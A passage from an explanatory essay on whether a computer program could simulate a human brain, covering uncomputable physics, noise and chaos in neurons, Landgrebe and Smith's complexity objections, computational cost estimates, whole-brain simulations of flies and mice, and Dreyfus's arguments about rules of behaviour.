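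Other simple circuits do respond to the slope of their input, and Boche and Pohl show that for some computable inputs the output is uncomputable. They also prove that no program can reliably recognise these cases from a description of the input, either for these circuits or for the three-dimensional wave equation. Defending premise 2 therefore requires arguing that such cases don't occur in brains, because a simulator can't reliably check for them.

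For the Schrödinger equation, which governs quantum systems, the answer again depends on what information the program is given about the starting state. Weihrauch reports Zhong's proof that a Turing machine can compute how the quantum state of a single particle evolves, under a notion of computability closely related to measurement. But *Computing solutions of Schrödinger equations on unbounded domains* (2020) proves that if the program is given only a limit on the overall size of a computable starting state, no algorithm can find the solution in every case, even within a limited region.

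### Infinitely precise connections

In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann and the mathematician Eduardo Sontag found another way real numbers could let a system compute more than a Turing machine can. They studied networks of simple artificial neurons. At each step, every neuron adds up the outputs of the others, each multiplied by a fixed number called a weight. It then outputs this sum, or 0 if the sum is negative and 1 if it is greater than 1.

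According to *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021), what these networks can compute depends on their weights. With whole-number weights, a network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. With fractions, it is equivalent to a Turing machine. With arbitrary real numbers, it can compute any function from finite inputs to outputs, although this may take exponentially long.

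The extra power comes from information stored in the digits of a weight. Suppose that the *n*th binary digit of a weight *w* is 1 exactly when program *n* halts. To read the first digit, double *w* and see whether the result is at least 1. If it is, subtract 1. Then double again to read the second digit, and so on. (Siegelmann and Sontag's networks use a slightly different code, because their units can't make perfectly sharp comparisons.)

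Each doubling also doubles any error. An error of one millionth grows to about 1 after twenty doublings, so a network with errors that size could read about twenty digits before its answers became worthless.

One common objection to these networks is that an engineer would need the uncomputable weight to build one, and so would already need the power that the network is supposed to provide. This is a good objection to a plan for building a computer, but it doesn't apply to brains, because nobody builds them to a specification. If the strengths of the connections between neurons were exact real numbers, nearly all of them would be uncomputable, since nearly all real numbers are. So we need another reason to think that their endless digits make no difference.

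*On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, by Maass and Orponen, studies systems whose internal state is slightly and randomly disturbed at every step. The system must give the right yes-or-no answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. The paper proves that, under mild conditions on the noise, such a system can recognise only what a finite automaton can, however small the noise is. The theorem applies even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the system has unlimited time.

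Maass and Orponen's theorem also covers networks of spiking neurons. They suggest describing a biological network's state by when each neuron fired during the last 30 ms or so, with at most about 15 spikes per neuron.

A finite automaton can tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but it can't tell for every string whether there are as many 1s as 0s, because the difference may be larger than its states can record. Networks do even worse if the noise follows a bell curve. Maass and Sontag show in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that such a network can't reliably tell whether a string of any length began with a 0, because its memory of the first symbol fades. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata*, a later paper by Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, gives general conditions under which noise limits a system in these ways.

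These theorems remove the reason for thinking that the endless digits of a connection's strength could give a brain abilities that no program has. They don't prove that a program can compute everything a noisy brain does, because they are only about reliable yes-or-no answers. They also don't imply that brains are weaker than real computers, since a laptop with a fixed amount of memory is a finite automaton too.

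Other proposals for hypercomputation resemble the brain even less. An accelerating Turing machine takes one second for its first step, half a second for the second, a quarter for the third and so on, completing infinitely many steps in two seconds. It could determine whether any program halts by running all of the program's steps. One design uses machines that keep building smaller and faster copies of themselves, but the copies cannot keep shrinking because matter is made of atoms.

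In some solutions of Einstein's equations, an observer near a huge rotating black hole could receive, in a finite time, the results of a computer that runs forever. This system is an exception to the claim that Gandy's assumptions cover every discrete, deterministic machine. However, the computer would need unlimited matter and would have to run without ever breaking down. The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a quantum system that would settle into its lowest-energy state and so reveal whether an equation has whole-number solutions. Critics replied that the system needs infinite precision and that nobody could tell when it had settled.

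### Chance

As most physicists understand quantum mechanics, radioactive atoms decay at random. Suppose we watch a radioactive sample and write down 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for each second in which none does. If we continued forever, then with probability one no program could print the resulting sequence, because there are only as many programs as whole numbers and any particular endless sequence has probability zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as another reason why the bold thesis is too strong.

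But a program with access to random coin tosses can produce sequences with the same statistics. For example, to make an event happen with probability 1/3, which is 0.010101… in binary, the program tosses a coin, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails, until a toss differs from the corresponding digit of 1/3. The event happens if that last toss is a 0 and doesn't happen if it is a 1. This takes two tosses on average and works for any probability whose digits a program can compute.

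The coin doesn't enable the program to compute any new functions. Suppose a program with a coin answers each question in some family of yes-or-no questions correctly more than half the time. An ordinary program can then simulate it on every possible sequence of one toss, two tosses and so on. It adds up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" until one of them exceeds one half, and gives that answer. Similarly, *Computing over the Reals* doesn't count a fair coin as a device for computing an uncomputable function.

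An unfair coin could be different if its probability of heads were an uncomputable number. We could estimate the number's digits by tossing the coin many times, although each further binary digit would take about four times as many tosses. Premise 2 therefore requires the brain's probabilities to be computable. For trials to reveal an uncomputable number, the probability would have to stay the same over an enormous number of them. A connection between neurons is a poor candidate because its chance of passing on a signal changes with recent use.

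### Errors that double

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in a simulated brain double every 10 ms. In one second they double 100 times, which multiplies them by 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. To predict a voltage one second ahead to a given number of decimal places, the program needs the starting state to about 30 more places than that.

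| How far ahead | Doublings | Extra decimal places needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 10 | 3 |
| 1 second | 100 | 30 |
| 1 minute | 6,000 | about 1,800 |
| 1 hour | 360,000 | about 108,000 |
| 1 day | 8,640,000 | about 2.6 million |

This is no problem for computability. The number of extra digits needed grows only in proportion to the length of the prediction, and a phone could store 2.6 million digits many times over. If the brain were deterministic and we could give a program as many digits of the brain's state as it needed, chaos would not stop the program from predicting what the brain did.

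On the usual understanding of quantum mechanics, even perfect instruments could not supply 30 extra digits of a brain's state, because the brain has no state that precise. When a single ion crosses the membrane of a typical neuron, the voltage changes by only about a millionth of a millivolt, so decimal places beyond that have little meaning. A more precise description would need the positions and velocities of individual particles, and quantum mechanics limits how precisely a particle can have both.

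A single leaky neuron isn't chaotic between spikes. With a time constant of 20 ms, an error in its voltage shrinks to about 37% of its size every 20 ms. But near the threshold, a tiny error can add or remove a spike, and that change then affects many other neurons.

### What one extra spike does

London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, measured how far the effect of an extra spike spreads by recording from neurons in living rats' barrel cortex, the area that processes touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 extra spikes in the neurons it connects to and detectably raised the firing rate of the local network. If every extra spike had the same effect and nothing damped the growth, there would be 784 extra spikes at the next stage and nearly 22,000 at the one after that.

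London and colleagues calculated from this amplification that a neuron's voltage must vary by about 2.2 to 4.5 mV independently of the stimulus. That is thousands of times larger than the thousandth of a millivolt that could decide whether the leaky neuron in the worked example fired, so the brain could not behave reliably if its behaviour depended on such fine margins. London and colleagues concluded that the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, in which the number of spikes over a period matters but their exact timing does not.

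Other recordings suggest that some neurons are much more precise. For *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from one layer of the barrel cortex while mice touched objects with their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch began. The number of spikes per touch often varied as little as mathematically possible. (A neuron that averages half a spike per touch has to vary somewhat, because it can't fire half a spike.) Some of the apparent noise in other experiments may therefore come from movements and stimuli that the experimenters didn't control.

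The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* also disputes the idea that only firing rates matter. It cites recordings in which a neuron's voltage stays quiet and then makes large, brief jumps, as it would if many of its inputs fired together. But London and colleagues looked for very large, fast events of this kind and found them very rare. A single neuron can also affect behaviour. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents detected a rapid series of spikes that researchers triggered in one cell.

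A simulation therefore can't safely average over groups of neurons, and it may have to get the timing of spikes right to within a millisecond or less. But this is still a finite accuracy. The experimental results differ on how fine the relevant detail is, and none of them is evidence that a simulation would need unlimited accuracy.

### Predicting her future or producing a possible one

If the effects of one extra spike can spread through the brain, tiny errors will eventually change what a simulated person does. Whether this matters depends on the simulation's purpose. It might have to predict what one woman will actually do, such as order the fish tonight. Or it might only have to produce a future that her brain could have had, with the right probability for each possibility. In that case, if she would order the fish 80% of the time, the simulated woman should order it in 80% of runs.

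If chance events in the brain affect her choices, no method can achieve the first aim. Even a perfect physical duplicate of the woman, in a duplicate restaurant, would soon begin to differ from her and might order the steak. A program's failure on a test that her exact duplicate would also fail would be an odd reason to deny that her mind is computable. Deutsch's definition of perfect simulation also requires only the right probabilities. The simulation argument requires only the second aim, because premise 1 allows for probabilities.

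This is still more demanding than Turing's imitation of the differential analyser might suggest. The program has to have this woman's habits, memories and tastes, so its order must be one that she might make, not just one that some diner might make.

Noise makes the second aim much easier to achieve. Suppose a neuron's voltage receives independent noise every millisecond, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 mV. If the program's voltage is wrong by a thousandth of a millivolt just before the noise is added, the probability of any outcome changes by at most about 0.0004. At worst, these changes add up over many steps. To keep the total below 0.001 for an hour, the program needs each step to be accurate to about ten decimal places for one neuron, or about twenty for a brain of 86 billion neurons. If errors doubled every 10 ms, predicting one exact future for an hour would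 take about 108,000 extra places.

This calculation assumes that the noise is truly random. The variation that London and colleagues describe may not be random, because a deterministic network can also amplify small differences into irregular activity. But brains have other sources of noise, such as the random opening and closing of ion channels in neurons' membranes.

The calculation also assumes, from premise 2, that the program can compute each step. An uncomputable process could still make premise 2 false if it changed the probabilities of a person's actions. To do so, it would have to be robust, meaning that its effects would survive the brain's constant small disturbances. Pour-El and Richards's wave depends on infinitely fine ripples, and Siegelmann and Sontag's networks depend on infinitely precise weights, so neither is robust. *Computing over the Reals* asks whether any robust physical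 system is hard to simulate numerically, and leaves the question open.

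## Whether a working model of a brain can be obtained

Even if a program can compute the physics of any brain, simulating a particular brain still requires the right equations and a good enough description of its starting state. Jobst Landgrebe, a biochemist and software entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that nobody will ever have them.

### Why a model might be out of reach

Landgrebe and Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that nobody can emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. They say that emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour, and that nobody can build such a model for a complex system, which the brain and nervous system form. They also claim that emulating the nervous system is the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and conclude that no such machine is possible. This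 second claim could be false without affecting the argument against emulation, since engineers might build an intelligent machine that works quite differently from a brain.

"Complex" has a technical meaning here, which the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) summarises in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*. A complex system gains and loses parts, which are of many kinds and interact in different ways. All four basic physical forces act in it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting. It is also chaotic and "non-ergodic", a term explained below. Landgrebe and Smith accept that such systems obey the laws of physics. But they think a computer can emulate these systems only partially, and in *Why machines do not understand* (2023) they compare this to how a weather forecast emulates the weather.

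The book calls the impossibility mathematical, and gives the halting problem as an example of what that means. Landgrebe and Smith are more careful in the later *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). They argue that nobody can obtain a complex system's equations, parameters and starting conditions, and deny claiming "that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known". The halting problem is impossible in a different way, because no program can solve it however much anyone knows.

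### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity if the quantity's average over one long history equals its average over many parallel histories. Rolling a die is ergodic. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of these factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all possible histories grows by 5% a round. But over a long game, a single player gets each factor about equally often. Two rounds with one of each factor multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the typical player loses about 5% a round.

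Suppose everyone starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds, the average is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

Landgrebe and Smith use ergodicity to argue that a program can't learn how people behave from records of what they have done. A machine-learning program is fitted to past examples and is reliable only if new cases come from the same distribution. People and their surroundings keep changing, so good results on old data don't guarantee good results on new data. For example, a program trained on ten years of a woman's restaurant orders might keep predicting that she will order the fish after she becomes allergic to it.

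But a process can be non-ergodic and still follow a simple rule. The coin in the gamble never changes, so someone who recorded the factor by which wealth changed in each round, rather than wealth itself, would soon learn the rule and could calculate all the figures above. Simon gives the training of neural networks as another example. It is non-ergodic because a network can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best, yet a computer carries out every step. Landgrebe and Smith say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so they need another reason to think that brains follow no stable rules.

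A physical simulation also depends on fewer assumptions than a program that learns from behaviour. It requires only that the laws of physics stay the same, whereas the program extrapolates from old restaurant orders. If the simulation includes the woman's immune system, her allergy follows from the same chemistry that operated before she had it.

### Objections to the argument from physics

Landgrebe and Smith also make three objections to a version of the simulation argument. It holds that the brain is a finite physical system whose state changes according to quantum mechanics, so by Deutsch's principle a universal quantum computer can simulate it to any desired accuracy.

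They first object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that physics provides only very incomplete models, which mostly suit artificial or idealised settings. The principle is unproven, but the simulation argument needs it only for people and their surroundings, where physicists know the basic laws well. The two nuclear forces act mainly inside atomic nuclei, which the brain's chemistry leaves intact, and gravity is simple at this scale. Nearly everything else is electromagnetism. Physicists have the equations, although solving them for so many particles is extremely hard.

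The simulation would also need the quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the environment with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all this, and under quantum mechanics no procedure can read out the complete unknown state of even a single system. However, the simulation argument requires only finite accuracy, and this objection concerns whether we can find the program, not whether one exists.

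Their remaining objection is that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But the simulation argument doesn't need to predict the environment, because whatever reaches the woman's senses is part of the program's input. If a fire breaks out in the restaurant, the program receives the smoke and the shouting and must respond as she might. One faithful trajectory is one thing she could do, and repeated runs give the others.

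Landgrebe and Smith accept that a brain could be simulable in principle even if no one can obtain the necessary models in practice. So, apart from their doubts about Deutsch's principle, their case is not an objection to the simulation argument's premises. It does count against forecasts like Chalmers's that people will emulate a brain within centuries.

### How good the model has to be

The computer scientist William Rapaport thinks the case is too weak even against such forecasts. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), he argues that Landgrebe and Smith show only that nobody can model complex systems with the mathematics we have now. To show that no future mathematics could do it, they would need a proof like the one for the halting problem, and they don't give one. They do cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that such mathematics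 would ever come. Rapaport suggests that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have been just as pessimistic about understanding physics.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply. They say the discoveries would have to be more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and that nobody has proposed a way to make them. This is a good reason to expect slow progress, but it doesn't show that progress is impossible.

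Rapaport also objects that an intelligent machine doesn't need a perfect model of a brain or of the world. People drive cars and hold conversations with very incomplete knowledge, though they sometimes crash or miss a pun. The objection only partly applies, because the models that Landgrebe and Smith call "adequate" only have to be accurate enough for the task. But Rapaport is right that different tasks need different accuracy. There is no generic brain, and an artificial intelligence would only have to fall somewhere within the range of human ability, while a simulation of one particular woman has to meet a higher standard.

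Simon makes a similar distinction using hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict to the minute when a hurricane now at sea will reach land, but they can build models that produce hurricanes with the usual features. Similarly, we might be able to build a new brain of the same kind as an existing one without being able to copy it. Copying would matter to someone who hoped to live on as a computer program.

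The simulation argument falls between these two cases because it requires the right probabilities for one particular woman. Weather forecasters do something similar when they run a model many times from slightly different starting points and report a 70% chance of rain.

Simon also doubts that complex systems are impossible in principle to approximate well. The equations for three bodies moving under gravity have no general exact solution, yet NASA's DART and OSIRIS-REx missions reached their asteroids using approximations. This is weak evidence about brains, since only a few well-understood forces act on a spacecraft. Simon's more direct challenge is that healthy brains may not be very chaotic, in which case they may not meet Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of a complex system.

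### Watching a machine and opening it

Turing described a much simpler machine whose rules would be very hard to discover. He wrote a short program for the Manchester computer that took in one number and returned another, and wagered that nobody could work out the program's calculations from these numbers alone, even in a thousand years (Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues, 2017, *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*).

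Suppose a program accepts any whole number of up to sixteen digits and doubles it, except for one secret number, for which it returns zero. An investigator who tried one number a second would take about 160 million years, on average, to find the exception, while someone who could read the program would find it at once.

Turing used the example to argue that failing to find laws of human behaviour doesn't show that there are none. The Manchester program followed exact rules whether or not an observer could discover them.

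Thwaites and colleagues apply the wager to neuroscience. The brain receives tens of thousands of inputs and does far more complicated things with them than the Manchester program did. Even for that program, the investigator might have to consider more candidate equations than there are atoms in the observable universe. Measuring the electrical charge on the machine's components would help, because it could rule out many candidates. Thwaites and colleagues doubt that brain measurements and faster computers will help enough in the foreseeable future, but they stress that the wager shows only that modelling the brain is slow, not impossible.

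Their pessimism applies mainly to attempts to find equations for whole mental capacities. They mention a database of brain-related equations, the Kymata Atlas, whose most requested search terms include "morality", "consciousness" and "ego". To simulate a brain, researchers need a map of how its parts fit together and equations for those parts, such as ion channels and synapses, which can be studied separately. They don't need an equation for morality. The simulation can then use the same few equations billions of times with different numbers. Similarly, an engineer could copy the Manchester computer's circuits and the contents of its memory without knowing what the program did.

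But a scan of a brain's structure is less informative than a program listing. It records where the cells and connections are at one moment, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience. Researchers have to infer these properties or measure them separately. In 2013 the European Commission gave the Human Brain Project €1 billion to build an accurate mathematical model of the brain. Thwaites and colleagues report that the project had to scale back its goals after widespread criticism from scientists.

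### Whether any computer could run it

Dreyfus raised another possible obstacle, that the calculation might be too large for any computer the laws of physics allow. *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) cites H. J. Bremermann's claim that no system can process more than 2 × 10<sup>47</sup> bits per second per gram of its mass. Bremermann applied this limit to a computer as heavy as the Earth, 6 × 10<sup>27</sup> grams, running for the age of the Earth, which he took to be a billion years. A year has about 3.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this computer could process at most about 4 × 10<sup>91</sup> bits.

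Bremermann was concerned with programs that search through branching possibilities. If every step offers two choices, 305 steps produce more than 4 × 10<sup>91</sup> paths, so even this computer couldn't check them all. Dreyfus inferred that simulating the brain as a physical system may also be impossible, because it would take so much calculation.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the size of those calculations in a 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. The answer depends on how much detail the simulation must include. These are some of their rough figures for simulating a human brain at its normal speed:

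| What the simulation tracks | Number of items | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10<sup>8</sup> groups, 10<sup>13</sup> connections | 50 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 10<sup>15</sup> connections | 8,000 | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>15</sup> compartments | 10,000 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
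| Amounts of proteins and other chemicals | 10<sup>19</sup> amounts | 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Single molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> molecules | 3.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>43</sup> |

Even the last row is within Bremermann's limit. If each operation processes 1,000 bits, the simulation needs 10<sup>46</sup> bits per second, a rate the limit allows for a computer weighing a twentieth of a gram. Nobody knows how to build a computer remotely that efficient, but Dreyfus suggested that physics itself might forbid the calculation, and this limit does not. The amount of computation stays manageable because it grows in proportion to the number of parts and the length of the simulation, whereas in a branching search it doubles with every step.

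If thinking depended on large quantum states, Dreyfus might be right about ordinary computers that store every amplitude, because the amplitudes of about 305 quantum bits would be too many even for Bremermann's Earth-sized machine. A quantum computer could avoid this difficulty.

How soon a brain could be simulated depends heavily on the level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that sometime between 2019 and 2042, a million dollars would buy enough processing power to simulate a brain's spiking neurons, if computers kept improving at the rates they assumed. For a simulation of single molecules, the range was 2111 to 2201. The fastest supercomputers now perform more than 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, though they cost far more than a million dollars.

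Nobody knows which row of the table is detailed enough. To help find out, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest simulating a small system as precisely as possible, then removing detail until its behaviour noticeably changes. This would directly test premise 3 of the simulation argument, that some finite accuracy preserves everything that matters to behaviour.

### What simulations have reproduced

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and in 1986 biologists published a nearly complete map of the connections between them, called a connectome. The map did not immediately give them a working model of the worm, because it doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another or, in many cases, whether that effect is excitatory or inhibitory.

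*OpenWorm* (2014) describes a project to simulate this worm and discusses how to judge the result. Biologists have no agreed definition of life or intelligence to measure a model against, whereas astronomers can compare a predicted orbit of Mercury with the observed one because both have a clear mathematical form. David Harel therefore proposed a test modelled on Turing's imitation game, in which the simulation has to pass for a real worm. Like Turing's imitation of the differential analyser, a successful simulation would only have to behave like some worm, not predict what a particular worm will do. The project also aims to find out how much biological realism a model needs to reproduce more complex behaviour.

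In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections, wired according to a connectome. The model treats every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind worked through by hand earlier. Each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits others. The model leaves out the neurons' shapes, most of their chemistry and any learning.

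Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and observed which other neurons became active. The model correctly identified neurons that respond to taste and are required for a fly to start feeding. It also predicted which neurons in the feeding region would make motor neurons fire, and the researchers tested these predictions by using light to activate neurons in living flies. The model was similarly successful for the circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

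The simulated fly had no body, so the model reproduced the signals for feeding and grooming rather than the movements. It also covered only a small part of what flies do. In Landgrebe and Smith's terms it is a partial model, and they don't deny that partial models are possible. But it shows that a scan of a brain's structure, combined with very simple equations, can predict aspects of behaviour that nobody programmed into the model. Simple equations may be enough for a short path from taste to movement but fail for memory or mood, which depend more on the chemistry that the model omits.

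Simulations of mammalian brains are larger but have so far been tested less directly against behaviour. In 2025 a team from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with roughly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The neurons were much more detailed than those in the fly model. But no one has a complete connectome of a mouse cortex, so the team assembled the wiring from data on many animals. The run showed that a computer can simulate a cortex of this size in this much detail. The simulated cortex did not control a body, so there was no behaviour to compare with a mouse's.

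## The argument that human conduct does not follow formal rules

An old objection to the idea that people are machines is that no exact rules exist for conduct such as ordering dinner or keeping a promise. Turing discussed it in 1950 as the argument from informality of behaviour. A program that simulates a brain has exact rules for cells or molecules, but none for such conduct.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

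Turing's example was a driver at a traffic light. She may have a rule to stop on red and go on green, but a fault might make both colours appear at once. She may decide that stopping is safest, and that decision may cause a new difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules to cover every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

The objection continues that a person who regulated their life by a definite set of rules would be no better than a machine, and that since there are no such rules, people cannot be machines. This doesn't follow, because something that doesn't regulate itself by rules of conduct may still be a machine, just as something that isn't a trout may still be a fish.

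Turing thought that people might miss this gap because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing believed that something is a machine of some sort if and only if complete laws of behaviour govern it, so people would not be machines if they had no such laws.

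The lack of complete rules for what to do at traffic lights is not evidence that no complete laws govern human behaviour. A long, fruitless search for such laws would not be evidence either, as Turing meant to show with his wager about the Manchester program.

### Dreyfus's charge of equivocation

Hubert Dreyfus accepted part of this reply, that there may be rules that describe what a person will do even if we can't find rules for what she should do. But in *What Computers Can't Do* he asked why anyone should assume that such rules exist. Human behaviour is certainly lawful if "lawful" just means orderly. The claim that a computer program could express this order is much stronger, and Dreyfus thought that its proponents should have to support it.

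Dreyfus used the term "epistemological assumption" for the claim that formal rules can describe all behaviour that isn't arbitrary, and that a computer can use these rules to reproduce it. The psychological assumption adds that people themselves follow such rules, perhaps unconsciously. Brey (2001) points out in *Hubert Dreyfus* that artificial intelligence could succeed even if the psychological assumption is false, because a program could match people's intelligent behaviour without imitating how they think.

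Riding a bicycle illustrates the difference. When a bicycle starts to fall to the right, the rider turns the handlebars to the right, and the resulting curve pushes her back to the left. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the rule for this as follows: for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the path is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. A cyclist who leans by 5 degrees needs a turning radius of about 10.5 metres at 3 metres per second, and about 42 metres at twice that speed.

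Polanyi found that even physicists, engineers and bicycle manufacturers generally didn't know the principle by which a cyclist keeps her balance. He thought that anyone who steered by the rule would fall off, because it leaves out other factors that matter in practice. For Dreyfus, the rule describes the rider's competence, or what she can do, but doesn't explain how she does it. Similarly, the planets move according to differential equations without solving them.

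Formal laws describe the motion of the planets, which also seems to support the epistemological assumption. The nervous system obeys physics and chemistry too, so perhaps formal laws describe human behaviour. Dreyfus accepted much of this argument. If the brain is like an analogue computer made of salt solutions whose electrical properties change with local concentration, we could in principle write the equations for these solutions, and a digital computer could solve them. Apart from his worry about Bremermann's limit, Dreyfus didn't dispute that the computer could reproduce the resulting behaviour.

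But Dreyfus denied that simulating the brain would make the person's own thinking formalisable. Suppose the waiter tells the woman in the restaurant, "I'm afraid the fish is off." She has to work out whether the fish has gone bad or run out. A computer simulating her brain works out how ions move. Dreyfus would say that the computer is processing information about chemistry, which is entirely different from the information she is processing. A computer can also solve the equations of motion for planes and boats, but nobody concludes from this that a boat is a Turing machine. In the same way, the brain simulation's success would be no reason to think that exact rules lead from the waiter's words to what he meant.

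This mistake is easy to make because "behaviour" can mean either bodily movement, which physics describes, or meaningful action. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) contrast saluting with greeting. Anyone who repeats the movement of a salute has saluted again, but a greeting has to change with the social situation, and the same movement in a different setting may come across as hostile, mad or a joke. A simulation could compute the path of the woman's hand as she waves to a friend without containing any rule for greeting people.

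Dreyfus made this charge against both Turing and Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence. It fits Minsky better, because Minsky held that mental processes resemble the symbol associations and tree-like storage of computer programs. Turing explicitly defined laws of behaviour as laws of nature applied to a man's body, and concluded only that a man governed by such laws would be some sort of machine, not necessarily a digital one.

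Dreyfus also went too far in calling the two kinds of information entirely different. A program that simulates a pocket calculator's transistors solves equations about voltages, but anyone who knows how the calculator represents digits can read the answer to 3 + 4 from the simulated voltages. Similarly, an accurate simulation of the woman's brain would contain whatever patterns her brain uses to keep track of the fish. We still wouldn't know from it whether one belief leads to another by rules, or what those rules are.

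### "The idea is in the pen"

Linguistics also gave hope to supporters of the epistemological assumption. Noam Chomsky and his followers had found formal rules that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and make no reference to vocal cords or brain cells. Dreyfus accepted this as a real success. But these rules describe only speakers' general ability to recognise grammatical sentences, and a machine that converses also needs knowledge of how people use a sentence on a particular occasion.

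Dreyfus's example was the sentence "The idea is in the pen." In a conversation about promising authors, listeners may find the sentence odd, but they understand that an author has an idea and still has to write the book. A program might have rules about which physical objects fit into pig pens, playpens and fountain pens. Since an idea is not a physical object, the program could only reject the sentence or make an arbitrary guess.

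Dreyfus wrote that "programmed behavior is either arbitrary or strictly rulelike," which he thought left programmers with two options. They could let the machine fail on each new usage and then revise its rules, but it would always lag behind people. Or they could give the machine rules for every usage in advance, including rules for how to break the rules and still make sense. But speakers could break those rules too, and rely on context to make themselves understood. Dreyfus admitted that this argument wasn't conclusive, because our feeling that we could go on breaking rules forever might be mistaken.

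### The regress of rules

He therefore turned to an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. It starts from the formalist's belief that all behaviour follows rules unless it is arbitrary. Suppose a walker follows the rule "go where the signpost points". She still has to know whether to go the way its finger points or the opposite way, and whether to keep to the footpath or cut across country. Another rule could tell her how to read signposts, but she would have to interpret that rule too. If applying a rule always requires another rule, she can never start walking.

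People do follow signposts, so the regress must stop somewhere. Wittgenstein thought it stops when the meaning of the rule is clear enough for what we are trying to do. Dreyfus argued that for a computer it must instead stop at data that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card, because a computer is not in a situation and isn't trying to do anything.

If human behaviour worked the same way, specific features of the environment would have to trigger it, as a red spot triggers feeding in a baby herring gull. Dreyfus thought this implausible, given how flexibly people use words. But he conceded that this objection might not convince someone committed to the epistemological assumption. A full refutation would have to disprove what he called the ontological assumption, the belief that the world can be analysed into definite, independent facts.

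The regress is a problem only for someone who has to understand a rule before applying it. A Turing machine that adds two numbers doesn't need a further rule for reading "write 0, move right", because its table describes what its parts do, as Newton's law describes what a planet does. The machine can break down, but it can't misread the table as a clerk could.

The regress is a good argument against the idea that all intelligent conduct consists of interpreting rules. In Turing's terms, it applies to rules of conduct but not to laws of behaviour. It doesn't show that a program can't simulate a brain, because the program can start from the light that reaches the eyes and the sound that reaches the ears. A cell in the retina can respond to light in a regular way even though the whole person has no fixed response to a red light, since what she does also depends on billions of other cells.

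Dreyfus's claim that programs must be either arbitrary or strictly rulelike also overlooks programs that have strict rules at one level and none at another, such as the brain simulation he accepted in principle. If that simulation reproduces the woman's behaviour, it will respond sensibly to "the idea is in the pen", although its only rules are about ions.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down as rules

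Nobody has built that simulation, but engineers have built other programs that fit the description. Chess programs are an early example. Dreyfus thought that a computer could play chess in principle, because the rules are explicit, but he called chess an uncomputable game in practice. Many people believe he said computers would never play good chess, but Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, show that he didn't.

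Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasons. No computer can search through all possible chess games, which number at least 10<sup>120</sup> by the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate. Chess seems to have no mathematical shortcut like the one for nim, a simple game in which players take turns removing matchsticks. Expert players can't fully state their sense of which moves are worth considering, because any rule they give has exceptions.

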